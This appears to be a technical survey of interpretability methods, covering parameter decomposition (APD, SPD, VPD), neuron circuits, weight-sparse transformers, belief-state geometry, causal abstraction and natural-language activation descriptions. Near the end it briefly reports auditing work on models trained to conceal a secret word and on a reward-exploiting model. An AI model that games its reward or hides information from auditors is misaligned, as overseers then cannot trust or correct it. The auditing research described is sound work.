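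### Splitting a matrix into parts

A weight matrix $W$ turns one activation into another, and mathematicians can write any matrix as a sum of simpler ones. The simplest have the form $uv^{\top}$ and are called rank-one matrices. Applied to an activation $a$, such a matrix gives

$$(uv^{\top})a = (v^{\top}a)\,u$$

It reads how far the activation extends along the direction $v$, and writes that amount of the direction $u$.

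There are infinitely many ways to split a matrix into such parts, so writing it as a sum explains nothing by itself. Parameter decomposition chooses among these splits based on which parts the network needs on each input. In a good decomposition, a researcher can remove most of the parts on any input without changing the network's output, and the network needs different parts for different inputs.

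The toy network that stores five features at the corners of a pentagon has a weight matrix with two rows and five columns, one column for each feature. A good decomposition splits this matrix into five parts, each of which keeps one column and sets the others to zero. If an input contains only the third feature, the other four parts output zero, so removing them doesn't change the result. Singular value decomposition, the standard way to factor a matrix, would return only two parts, and the network would need both for almost every input.

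In this example, the five parts correspond to the five directions that an ideal SAE would find. The two approaches give different results when activations have structure that the network doesn't use, as in the examples from Chughtai and Bushnaq, because a part that reads an unused direction has no effect on the output.

### From whole-network components to rank-one parts

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first of these methods, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD). APD looks for components that add up to the network's weights and are as simple as possible, with as few as possible needed for any one input. During training, it estimates how much each component contributes to the output on each example and keeps only the top contributors active.

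Apollo Research's announcement of the method (2025) lists three tests on toy networks whose mechanisms the researchers knew. APD recovered features stored in superposition, separated computations that a network had compressed into shared neurons, and identified representations spread across layers. An SAE trained on one layer would capture only part of such a representation. Like an SAE's recovery of planted features, these results show that the method can find the right answer when one exists, under conditions its designers chose.

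APD was impractical for larger networks because every component included a full-sized copy of every matrix, so a thousand components would take up a thousand times as much memory as the network itself. Its results also depended heavily on settings such as the number of components to keep active.

In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD), Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) replaced these components with rank-one subcomponents, each belonging to a single matrix. For a 768-by-768 matrix, a subcomponent takes 1,536 numbers instead of 589,824. Researchers can later group subcomponents that the network tends to use together. SPD also replaced the fixed number of active components with a trained function that predicts which subcomponents the network needs. Bushnaq et al. report that SPD handled slightly larger and more complex networks, avoided a tendency for the learned weights to shrink, and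 recovered the known mechanisms in toy networks more accurately.

Christensen and Riggs then used SPD to find induction heads (attention heads that continue a repeated pattern) in a toy transformer, and also applied it to part of GPT-2 small. But when SPD's developers tried it on whole language models, it produced subcomponents that only appeared to be removable. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) responded with adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD) in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*.

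### How VPD works

VPD writes each weight matrix as

$$W = \sum_{c} u_c v_c^{\top} + \Delta$$

The sum runs over the subcomponents. These can outnumber the matrix's rows or columns, which allows for superposition. The remainder $\Delta$ is whatever the subcomponents leave out, so the parts add up to the real weights. VPD always treats $\Delta$ as something the network should be able to do without.

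Next, a separate neural network assigns each subcomponent a causal importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at each token position. A value of 1 means that removing the subcomponent would change the output, and 0 means that removing it should not. VPD trains this network together with the subcomponents. In the main experiment, it was a transformer with eight layers, twice as many as the model under study. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, compared with the model's 67 million. The importance values therefore come from a larger network that nobody has interpreted.

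To test the importance values, VPD multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c, \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1$$

and runs the model with the altered weights. If $g_c$ is 1, the mask is always 1 and the subcomponent stays. If $g_c$ is 0, the mask can take any value from 0 to 1, so VPD can remove the subcomponent wholly, partly or not at all. If $g_c$ is 0.3, at least 30% of it remains.

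VPD chooses the values $r_c$ in two ways. Stochastic ablation draws them at random, as SPD did. Adversarial ablation repeatedly adjusts them in whichever direction increases the error, to find the values that damage the output most. The training objective is a weighted sum of five terms.

| Loss term | What it penalises | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the output under the worst masks found | Parts that only appear removable |
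| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the output under random masks | Stalled training and poor average accuracy |
| Importance minimality | The total importance of all subcomponents | Treating everything as necessary |
| Frequency minimality | Subcomponents that are important on many inputs | Packing unrelated jobs into one part |
| Remainder size | The squared size of $\Delta$ | Leaving computation outside the parts |

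Of the two minimality terms, only frequency minimality favors splitting a subcomponent that does two unrelated jobs. Let $s_c$ be the sum of $g_c^{\,p}$ over all positions in a batch of text, where $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. Up to constant factors, the importance penalty is $\sum_c s_c$ and the frequency penalty is $\sum_c s_c \log_2(1+s_c)$. Suppose one subcomponent is fully important at 512 positions, 256 for each job. Splitting it into two leaves the importance penalty at 512 but lowers the frequency penalty from about 4,609 to 4,099. Bushnaq and colleagues added the frequency term after they noticed subcomponents with two unrelated roles, one when the incoming activation pointed along the reading direction and another when it pointed the opposite way.

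### Parts that cancel

VPD requires that unimportant parts can be removed in any combination without changing the output, which is much stricter than requiring that they can all be removed at once. Suppose that on some input, part A raises the score of a word by 5 and part B lowers it by 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a test that only removes them together would count both as unimportant. But removing only A lowers the score by 5, and removing only B raises it by 5, so VPD's condition makes both parts important on this input.

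The condition matters when researchers combine explanations. Suppose a second input needs A but not B. A model made of the parts that explain either input would then include A without B and get the first input wrong.

Bushnaq and colleagues also describe an extreme case in which each training example gets its own set of weights, tuned to produce the right output and treated as the only important part on that example. This would reproduce the training data perfectly but would only be a lookup table. VPD rules it out because the sets made for other examples may be switched on at the same time, and they would ruin the output.

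Random masks would easily expose one large cancelling pair, but not many small ones. If there are 100 pairs, each contributing +0.1 and −0.1, drawing every mask at random between 0 and 1 typically changes the score by about 0.4. An adversary that keeps all the positive parts and removes all the negative ones changes it by 10. This explains how SPD's results could look good on average and still be unsound. For decompositions trained without an adversary, Bushnaq and colleagues could find masks that made the model's predictions worse than random.

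The same arithmetic shows why complete robustness is too strict a requirement. A network with superposition contains many idle circuits that each add a little noise, which normally averages out. An unrestricted adversary could keep only the noise that points in one direction, making every idle circuit look important. When evaluating VPD, the team therefore makes the adversary use the same values $r_c$ across a whole batch of text, so it must find flaws that affect many inputs. The team has not settled how much robustness is enough.

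### Results on a four-layer language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a 67-million-parameter transformer they had trained on the Pile, a large text dataset. They split 24 of its matrices, all except those that convert tokens to activations and back, into 38,912 subcomponents. Of these, 9,972 were "alive", meaning their average importance exceeded one in a million. On average, 205 had nonzero importance at each position, about 2% of those alive. By comparison, singular value decomposition would split the same matrices into as many as 18,432 parts without showing which ones matter for a given input.

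The decomposed model's accuracy depends on what researchers do with the unimportant parts. The table gives the loss and the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it reached that loss. All rows leave out the remainder.

| What stays in the model | Loss | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important ones, plus random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 26.9% |
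| Every subcomponent with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Each subcomponent in proportion to its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The 82% figure shows that the subcomponents add up almost to the original weights, but it doesn't test the claim that a few suffice on each input. The relevant figure for that claim is 11.8%, from the row that keeps only the 205 or so subcomponents with nonzero importance. This is still respectable, since OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4 recovered 10% when it replaced a single layer, and VPD replaces all of them. The comparison is rough because the models are so different. Bushnaq and colleagues note that they could easily have raised the figure by training for it directly, but that this would have rewarded the cheating that the random and adversarial masks are meant to prevent.

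The decomposition was much less robust than the team wanted. They measured the divergence between the predictions of the original and the masked model, which is zero when the two agree. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would score at most 10.8. So by 160 steps, removing only parts that VPD classifies as unimportant makes the predictions confidently wrong. The team expects that better training could make the decomposition substantially more robust.

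### What the subcomponents do

VPD splits the matrices that produce attention patterns, whereas earlier attribution graphs built from transcoders take those patterns as given. It represents attention as interactions between query subcomponents, which read the current token, and key subcomponents, which read earlier ones.

In the second layer, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent were important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens respectively, and together they direct attention to recent tokens. When the team removed the query subcomponent, attention to the recent past fell sharply in every head that had attended to it, while removing any other query subcomponent had no distinguishable effect. Researchers usually attribute this behaviour to a single "previous token head", but here it was spread across several heads. The same query subcomponent also interacts with a key subcomponent for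 punctuation and line breaks, which directs attention to earlier boundaries in the text.

A rarer interaction links verbs such as "is" and "seems" to an earlier "it" or "there". The query subcomponent activates on most such verbs, but it usually matters only after "it", "there" or "here", because it affects attention only if a matching key is present. The matching is crude and sometimes links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

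The team also traced whole computations. In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". They searched for the smallest set of subcomponents that preserved this prediction. When they removed everything else, six were enough, and the probability of "her" rose to 0.895. The six form two paths: one carries information about femaleness from "princess" to "lost" through attention in the last layer, and the other detects a verb that a pronoun is likely to follow.

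The six subcomponents explain only part of the model's behavior, because the word's probability fell below 0.0005 under adversarial masks. A search that included adversarial masks kept 150 subcomponents, which held the probability at 0.443. The six are therefore enough to produce the word, but they leave out most of what the model does, including suppressing other answers. Bushnaq and colleagues think the same problem affects much of the earlier work on circuits, in which researchers found small subnetworks by removing everything else at once. They don't claim to understand all 150 subcomponents.

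They also compared the "princess" sentence with "The prince lost his crown". The graph for the "prince" sentence has 160 subcomponents, 95 of which appear at the same positions in the "princess" graph. When they ran the "princess" sentence with only the six main subcomponents from the "prince" sentence, the model predicted "his". This suggests that the model predicts a male pronoun by default.

The other example is the text "< u , v", after which the model predicts a closing angle bracket with a probability of 0.547. Two MLP subcomponents specialise in that kind of bracket. Removing both lowered the probability to 0.046 and shifted the model's predictions toward other closing symbols, so the model still had the information that something was open. The second layer's attention brings forward information about the opening bracket, which helps trigger a query in the third layer specific to opening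 symbols, so the two layers work partly in sequence.

Like attribution graphs, these accounts describe how strongly parts influence one another, but not the function that turns upstream values into downstream ones. That function is especially hard to describe when many subcomponents feed the same neurons. Bushnaq and colleagues found early signs that most pairs of subcomponents interact little, but they consider the evidence far from definitive.

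### Editing a model by hand

If subcomponents are real mechanisms, researchers should be able to change one and predict the result. The team chose a subcomponent that was important on the first character of text emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". They kept its reading direction and replaced its writing direction with one that promotes the letter "o", so that the model would turn emoticons into surprised faces. The edit worked, with some side effects on other text.

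For comparison, they fine-tuned the model with LoRA to do the same thing. With 10 training examples, LoRA caused less disturbance near the emoticons than the manual edit, but more across text in general. With 947 examples, LoRA did better on both measures. The team had picked a favourable case, because the model happened to have subcomponents devoted to emoticons. The edit shows that a subcomponent can be changed predictably, but gives little reason to prefer manual editing when training examples are available.

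### Against transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with transcoders by replacing all four of the model's MLP blocks at once. For a given number of active parts, VPD raised the loss less than transcoders did under each of three ways of counting parts. To test readability, the team showed a language model several texts on which a part was active and one on which it wasn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. VPD's subcomponents scored about as well as ordinary transcoder latents, provided the researchers ignored importance values below 0.1.

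The comparison of losses favoured VPD. VPD learns to reproduce the model's final output, whereas transcoders normally learn to reproduce each layer's output. When the team trained transcoders on the final output too, VPD's advantage disappeared. In one matched comparison, transcoders raised the loss by about 0.23, and VPD raised it by about 0.42.

VPD kept a different advantage, which is that its performance depended less on the input. A transcoder can receive either the original model's activations or activations that already contain the errors of earlier transcoders, and transcoders trained on one kind of input did badly on the other. Those trained on original activations raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5 when their inputs contained each other's errors, while VPD raised it by 0.32 to 0.42 across every arrangement the team tested. The transcoders seem to have learned to compensate for a particular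 pattern of errors, which lowers the loss without matching what each layer does. VPD's stability is better evidence for it than the original comparison, because a faithful description of a layer should not depend on which other layers have been replaced.

### Splitting and repeated runs

SAEs and transcoders tend to split features as their dictionaries grow. The weekday circle shows why VPD should resist this. Suppose a matrix $R$ adds two days by rotating the circle. A transcoder could use seven parts, one for each day:

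$$P_j = R\,a_j a_j^{\top}$$

Each part reads day $j$ and writes the day two places later, so only one is necessary on any input. But VPD allows the other six to be on too. If all seven are on, their sum is $3.5R$, and the output is three and a half times too long. If only Monday's and Tuesday's parts are on when the day is Monday, the output is too long and points about 19 degrees away from the right answer. Two parts that read perpendicular axes of the plane avoid these errors because they add up to exactly $R$. VPD should therefore favour a description with two parts, even though most days then need both.

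The team trained VPD with half, one, two and four times the original number of subcomponents. They counted a subcomponent as alive if it was active at least once in a million tokens. Between 6,500 and 7,000 were alive each time, whereas the number of live transcoder latents grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size. The team also looked for parts of a small decomposition that resembled more than one part of a large one, with a cosine similarity above 0.5. This was true of 57% of latents in per-layer transcoders and 2.7% of VPD's subcomponents.

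The steady count is good evidence that extra capacity doesn't produce ever finer parts, though it doesn't show that VPD finds the same parts each time. The 2.7% is weaker evidence, because few subcomponents can have two close matches in another run if most have none. Even between runs that differed only in their random seed, a subcomponent's closest match had an average cosine similarity of only 0.48 for writing directions and 0.52 for reading directions.

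Ordinary per-layer transcoders were much more consistent, at 0.81. Transcoders trained on the final output scored 0.44 or less, so the choice of objective may account for much of the difference. Some inconsistency is harmless, since any two perpendicular axes describe the weekday rotation equally well. Grouping subcomponents into larger components should remove this kind of inconsistency, but the grouped components scored only 0.32, little better than the 0.28 for ungrouped rank-one matrices. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have a range of equally faithful decompositions. If so, decomposing weights instead of activations still does not produce a single correct list of parts.

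### Larger models

The four-layer model is tiny by current standards, and researchers had trained SAEs on GPT-4 two years earlier. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) ran the best outside test of VPD at a larger scale in *Weights Read and Write Features*. They decomposed one weight matrix in each of three models and repeated the odd-one-out test, in which guessing scores 0.20. They also deleted the subcomponents that most affected a chosen SAE latent and measured how far the effect was confined to that latent. They reported this as a ratio to the result of deleting the same number of random subcomponents, so a ratio of 1 is no better than random.

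| Model | VPD: odd one out | VPD: edit ratio | ASPD: odd one out | ASPD: edit ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.37 | 0.9 | 0.68 | 3.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 2.7 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.22 | 0.9 | 0.57 | 6.7 |

ASPD, their own method, learns an SAE-like dictionary and a set of weight parts together, and switches each part on when its matching latent is active. It also learns from the output of the matrix under study, whereas VPD learns from the model's final output, which in a deep model is many layers away. Training VPD on the matrix's output as well improved its scores only slightly.

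On the two larger models, VPD failed completely by these measures, but the test probably understates what it can do. Cao and colleagues trained it on 2 billion tokens per model, whereas the original run used about 13 billion on a far smaller model. They also used the same loss weights for all three models, although VPD's developers advise tuning the importance penalty for each new model. Adjusting this penalty automatically didn't change their conclusion. The edit test also defines a precise edit in terms of SAE latents, which suits a method built around them. Still, VPD's developers have not published a successful run at this scale, so the burden of proof remains with them.

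Scaling parameter decomposition to large models is another obstacle. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) describe it as resource-intensive and risky. They propose decomposing only the parts that handle chosen inputs and leaving everything else in one large component. They used this approach on a four-block transformer to extract a submodel that handles only CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. This could make the method practical for a specific question, but it gives up the aim of describing the whole model.

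### Which assumptions remain

Parameter decomposition drops the assumptions that activations are the right thing to decompose and that features are the basic units. It is a hypothesis that activations are sums of meaningful directions, whereas any weight matrix can be written exactly as a sum of rank-one matrices. It is still uncertain whether the parts that VPD selects are meaningful.

VPD keeps a weaker form of the one-dimensionality assumption. Each subcomponent reads from one direction and writes to one direction, so a mechanism that needs a plane has to be made up of several subcomponents. VPD includes a method for finding such groups, but Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used it because the individual subcomponents were already interpretable.

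Parameter decomposition still depends on sparsity. Its developers assume that a network doesn't use all its mechanisms equally on every input, because otherwise nobody could divide it into working parts. As with an SAE, a penalty reduces the number of active parts, so the figure of 205 partly reflects the researchers' settings. But VPD does check what happens when the supposedly inactive parts are restored, and it can represent parts that are almost always active, such as the pair behind attention to recent tokens.

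The method also still relies on labels that people can read, so it extends the monosemanticity assumption to parts of the weights. A language model wrote a short label for each subcomponent after seeing up to 30 passages where that subcomponent was important. Some labels missed what the subcomponent did. For example, the model gave labels about the text's meaning to subcomponents that respond to the first few positions in a text.

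Braun and colleagues hoped that parameter decomposition would provide a conceptual foundation for features by defining them through the mechanisms that use them. Cao and colleagues argue nearly the opposite, that the weights alone permit many decompositions and activations are needed to choose among them. They also show that a transcoder trained to imitate a single matrix can count as a parameter decomposition, because its encoder supplies the reading directions and its decoder supplies the writing directions. But neither that transcoder nor ASPD has to add up to the original weights or withstand arbitrary removals, the two requirements that most clearly distinguish VPD from methods based on activations. Cao and colleagues left out both requirements because adding them gave mixed or worse results.

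VPD depends on activations more than its name suggests, because its importance network takes them as input and a subcomponent counts as unimportant only relative to the training text. Whether it is better to start from mechanisms or from features is therefore a practical question. A study could answer it by tracing the same behaviour in the same model both ways and testing which account better predicts the effects of new interventions. Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with transcoders on loss, readability and splitting, but did not trace the pronoun or bracket examples with transcoders.

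## Other approaches that drop one of the assumptions

Parameter decomposition is one of several approaches that drop part of the features-and-circuits framing. The others differ in which part they drop, and some began before researchers applied sparse autoencoders to language models.

### Going back to neurons

The framing moved away from neurons because many of them respond to unrelated things, but researchers had already had some success studying them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that people who inspected recurrent networks by hand in 2015 and 2016 found single neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length. Similar work continued in language models. For example, *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2022) examines the neurons that make a verb agree with its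 subject.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares neurons directly with SAE latents. It drops the assumption that researchers have to learn a network's units from data. The architecture fixes the list of neurons, so these units can't change with a random seed or dictionary size, though they may not be natural ones.

Earlier comparisons with SAE latents had put neurons at a disadvantage. An MLP block computes one number for each neuron, then multiplies these numbers by a matrix to get the output that it adds to the residual stream. Researchers had compared SAE latents with the coordinates of that output, which are arbitrary. Arora and colleagues instead used the numbers computed for each neuron, and this change alone made circuits about 100 times smaller.

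They also changed how they scored a neuron's importance. The usual method averages gradients at several points between two inputs, such as "The parents" and "The parent". Their method, RelP, needs only one gradient. It replaces each nonlinear step with a linear one that gives the same result on the current input, then multiplies the gradient by the change in the neuron's activation between the two inputs. If the activation rises by 2, and each unit of increase adds 0.3 to the score of "are" relative to "is", the neuron scores 0.6. Another group developed RelP at the same time, but *RelP* (2025) uses neurons in its agreement experiment only as a baseline for SAE latents.

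Arora and colleagues tested circuits in Llama 3.1 8B by replacing the activations of all other neurons with their averages and checking whether the model still preferred the right verb form. They also replaced only the circuit's activations, to check that the preference disappeared. A circuit of roughly 100 neurons was enough to control the model's choice, and with about 200 both tests gave nearly perfect results. SAE latents did no better at the same circuit size. Using neurons also leaves no reconstruction error, so these circuits need no error nodes for the MLP blocks.

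The team then repeated the Dallas example from the attribution graphs of Claude. They found 257 important neurons in the chat version of Llama and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. Across 50 such questions, changing a single neuron usually switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

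The 23 neurons were chosen because their descriptions made sense, so the circuit looks tidier than it is. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret. A small circuit also doesn't show that each neuron in it has only one meaning, since a neuron that helps with agreement could also do something unrelated in other contexts. Like the attribution graphs, RelP takes attention patterns as given.

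Neuron circuits can also depend on linear representations. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) describes an attention head that writes the subject's number along a single direction. A neuron that reads this direction promotes plural verbs when its activation is positive and singular verbs when negative. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports that 18 neurons and one attention head carry the main agreement signal in Pythia-1B. The model learned agreement within the first 2% of training, but the circuit kept changing long afterward, so even a fixed list of neurons doesn't guarantee a stable mechanism.

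### Training networks to be readable

Researchers can train a network whose parts are readable from the start, so that they don't have to search for hidden units afterward. Elhage and colleagues tried this in 2022 with a special activation function. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues made the weights sparse instead in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). Their approach drops the assumption that activations are what should be decomposed, and it doesn't start from a finished network.

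After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights, until only about 1 in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which discourages the network from spreading a concept across many of them.

The team trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the loss at a chosen level. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks with the same overall loss.

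The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron in the first MLP block detects an opening quotation mark, and another records whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to predict the matching closing mark.

Gao and colleagues used a sparse model's circuit for nested lists to predict how the model would handle new inputs. The model marks each opening bracket, averages these marks over the preceding text, and closes two lists instead of one if the average is high enough. The researchers reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average, and the model did fail on long nested lists. Ordinary networks of similar ability failed too, which suggests that the finding wasn't limited to sparse models.

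This readability comes with a large loss of capability. For a fixed total number of parameters, models with sparser weights make worse predictions, and sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability, and they think such models are unlikely ever to reach the frontier. In more complex tasks, concepts were still partly spread over several units.

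Gao and colleagues therefore also tried to connect a sparse model to an existing ordinary one. They trained "bridges" that translate activations between the two, so that a researcher can change a readable part of the sparse model and carry the change over to the ordinary one. Switching the quotation mark signal in this way made the ordinary model much more likely to write a single quotation mark. They point out that each bridge can be viewed as a sparse autoencoder.

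*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can interpret a substantial fraction of the single nonzero weights, far more than in ordinary models. Korznikov and colleagues made the activations sparse instead of the weights, in a small transformer trained on children's stories. Descriptions of its neurons scored 0.866 for accuracy, compared with 0.605 for an ordinary model with the same loss and 0.5 for guessing. Circuits with a median of 12 neurons reproduced individual predictions. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per block to reach that loss. This is a smaller penalty than Gao and colleagues report, but children's stories are much easier to predict than most text.

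### Predicting the geometry from theory

Another approach derives the shape of a representation before looking for it. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) does this with computational mechanics, a theory first developed to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems.

Suppose a hidden process generates a sequence of tokens, moving between a few states as it does so. An observer who knows the rules but can't see the current state can assign a probability to each state. If $\eta$ is the list of these probabilities, the observer updates it after seeing token $x$ by

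$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf 1}$$

Each entry of the matrix $T^{(x)}$ gives the probability of producing $x$ while moving from one state to another. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

One simple process repeats a 0, a 1 and then a random digit. An observer who doesn't know where the sequence started gives each position a probability of one third. If the first two digits are 0 and 1, the next must be the random one. If they are 1 and 0, the next is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The next digit has an even chance of being 0 in both cases, but the possible sequences after it differ. The theory therefore predicts that a good predictor will distinguish the two cases, even though its prediction for the next digit is the same.

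Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial processes for which they could calculate every correct belief. In one process with three hidden states, the possible beliefs form a fractal inside a triangle. Using linear regression, the team found a plane in the 64-dimensional residual stream where the activations formed nearly the same fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training, and it held up when they fitted the regression to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. It disappeared when they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, so the regression wasn't just imposing the shape on the data.

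In another process, many beliefs led to the same next-token prediction. The team could recover the beliefs only by combining the activations of all layers. Distances between the recovered beliefs matched the theory closely ($R^2$ = 0.95), but differences in next-token predictions explained those distances poorly ($R^2$ = 0.31). Looking at one layer at a time, as is usual with SAEs, would have missed much of the structure.

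The approach drops one-dimensionality and sparsity, because a belief about three states occupies a plane and usually gives every state some probability. It keeps linearity, since a linear map recovers the geometry. It also doesn't depend on looking for familiar shapes, which is how researchers found most curved representations in language models. The theory predicted a fractal that nobody would have guessed without it. But the theory requires a known process, and nobody can write down the hidden states behind ordinary English text. The regression also shows only that the beliefs are present in the activations, not how the transformer uses them.

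### Starting from an algorithm

Causal abstraction also begins with a hypothesis, here about the algorithm a network follows. Geiger, Lu and colleagues published *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* in 2021, a year before *Toy Models of Superposition*. The approach needs no dictionary and drops the assumptions of one-dimensionality and sparsity, along with the search for a unique list of units.

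A researcher might hypothesize that a model answers weekday questions by storing the day and the number separately and then adding them. To test this, the researcher runs the model on "two days from Monday" and "three days from Friday", and copies the part that supposedly holds the day from the second run into the first. If the hypothesis is right, the answer should change from Wednesday to Sunday, and copying only the number instead should give Thursday. If the part copied for the day also holds the number, the answer will be Monday.

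Interventions of this kind have become common well beyond this research programme. Arora and colleagues cite studies that use them to examine grammar, arithmetic and how models track changing situations, and their own circuit tests also replace activations and measure the effect. Gao and colleagues write that they would need causal scrubbing, a related test from 2022, to be fully confident in their sparse circuits.

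The main weakness is that someone has to think of the algorithm first. Most work also keeps the linearity assumption by restricting alignment maps to rotations, since more flexible maps can fit almost any algorithm.

### Describing activations in ordinary language

The newest alternative uses a language model to describe activations in words. A sentence can describe a curve, a combination or a relation between concepts without splitting it into directions. The approach therefore drops the assumptions of linearity, one-dimensionality, sparsity and a unique set of units, and keeps only the focus on activations.

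In 2024, Pan and colleagues trained a model to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues expanded this into a general tool. They inserted activations into a copy of the original model, along with a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", and trained the copy to answer. They used about a million training examples, and in many of them the copy had to predict the words just before or after the ones that produced the activations.

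They tested the oracles on models that others had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle found the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On three of four auditing tasks, the oracles matched or beat the best other method of any kind. But the oracles also often gave wrong answers confidently, because their training hadn't taught them to express uncertainty.

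A correct answer doesn't prove that an oracle has learned anything about the other model's computation. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* On questions about facts such as a country's currency, a trained oracle like the one from Pan and colleagues scored 0.64 on average when it read Llama 3.1 8B's activations, and Llama 3.1 8B scored the same when it read the original text. The oracle could be reconstructing the text from the activations and answering from that. Li and colleagues also found that an oracle may answer from its own knowledge when it has knowledge the original model lacks.

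Karvonen and colleagues had a partial reply. They trained models on facts about fictional people, then gave the oracle activations from a prompt that contained only a person's name. For the open models, the oracle correctly answered about 14% of questions such as "What is this person's favorite food?", up from about 5% without oracle training. For Claude Haiku 3.5, it correctly answered 35%. The prompt didn't contain those facts, so the oracle must have read at least some of them from the activations.

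Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the need for questions with known answers. One model turns an activation $h$ into a description $z$, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training minimises

$$\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2$$

where $R$ is the second model. This is the same kind of target as an SAE's reconstruction error, with a passage of text in place of the list of latents. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt had proposed a similar design in 2023, and Slava Chalnev invented the method independently.

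This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be readable, so the team first trained both models on summaries by Claude, and then penalised the describer for drifting too far from that style. The second model could then reconstruct 60 to 80% of the variance in activations from the descriptions. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions helped explain why an early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Russian kept appearing in the descriptions long before the model used it, so the team suspected faulty training data. They later found training examples in which only the prompt had been translated.

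In another test, automated auditors investigated the reward-exploiting model from Marks and colleagues' auditing game. Auditors using natural language autoencoders could identify the underlying problem without access to the training data, while SAEs didn't reliably help.

The descriptions also contain many false statements about the text, and training didn't make them less common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend relying on recurring themes instead of individual claims. More seriously, a researcher can't tell which part of an activation produced a description. An SAE latent has a direction that anyone can inspect, but the describer is a large, uninterpreted network that may infer things the activation doesn't contain.

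Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that reconstruction is the wrong test, because a description may identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence from Chalnev's version of the method. That version's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were still better at classifying the same activations.

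Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested some descriptions by intervention. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of a planned rhyme, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. The new rhyme appeared about half the time. In another experiment, they changed a description so that even numbers were penalised instead of rewarded, and the model chose odd numbers more often. Šekrst and Geld accept that this shows a causal connection, but not that the model holds the belief the description attributes to it.

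*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) provides further evidence that reconstruction can improve while descriptions become less useful. In experiments on Qwen3-8B, descriptions improved on every measure early in training. Later, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less likely to reveal a plausible method of solving a maths problem or the period in which a book was written. A short final stage that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones made the descriptions substantially more accurate, but they became vague if that stage went on too long.

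For now, the method works best as a source of hypotheses. It also takes a lot of compute, generating up to 500 tokens to describe a single activation, so it is impractical to run on every token of a long conversation.

### What the alternatives keep

All of these approaches except natural language descriptions keep at least two of the framing's five assumptions in some form. The dates in the table refer to early work of each kind.

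| Approach | Early work | Linearity | One dimension | Sparsity | Unique units | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron circuits | 2015 | Kept | Kept | Kept | Fixed by the architecture | Kept |
| Readable networks (weight-sparse) | 2022 | Kept | Kept | Moved to the weights | Fixed during training | Dropped |
| Belief states | 2024 | Kept | Dropped | Dropped | Given by the theory | Kept |
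| Causal abstraction | 2021 | Usually kept | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped | Kept |
| Natural language descriptions | 2023 | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped | Kept |

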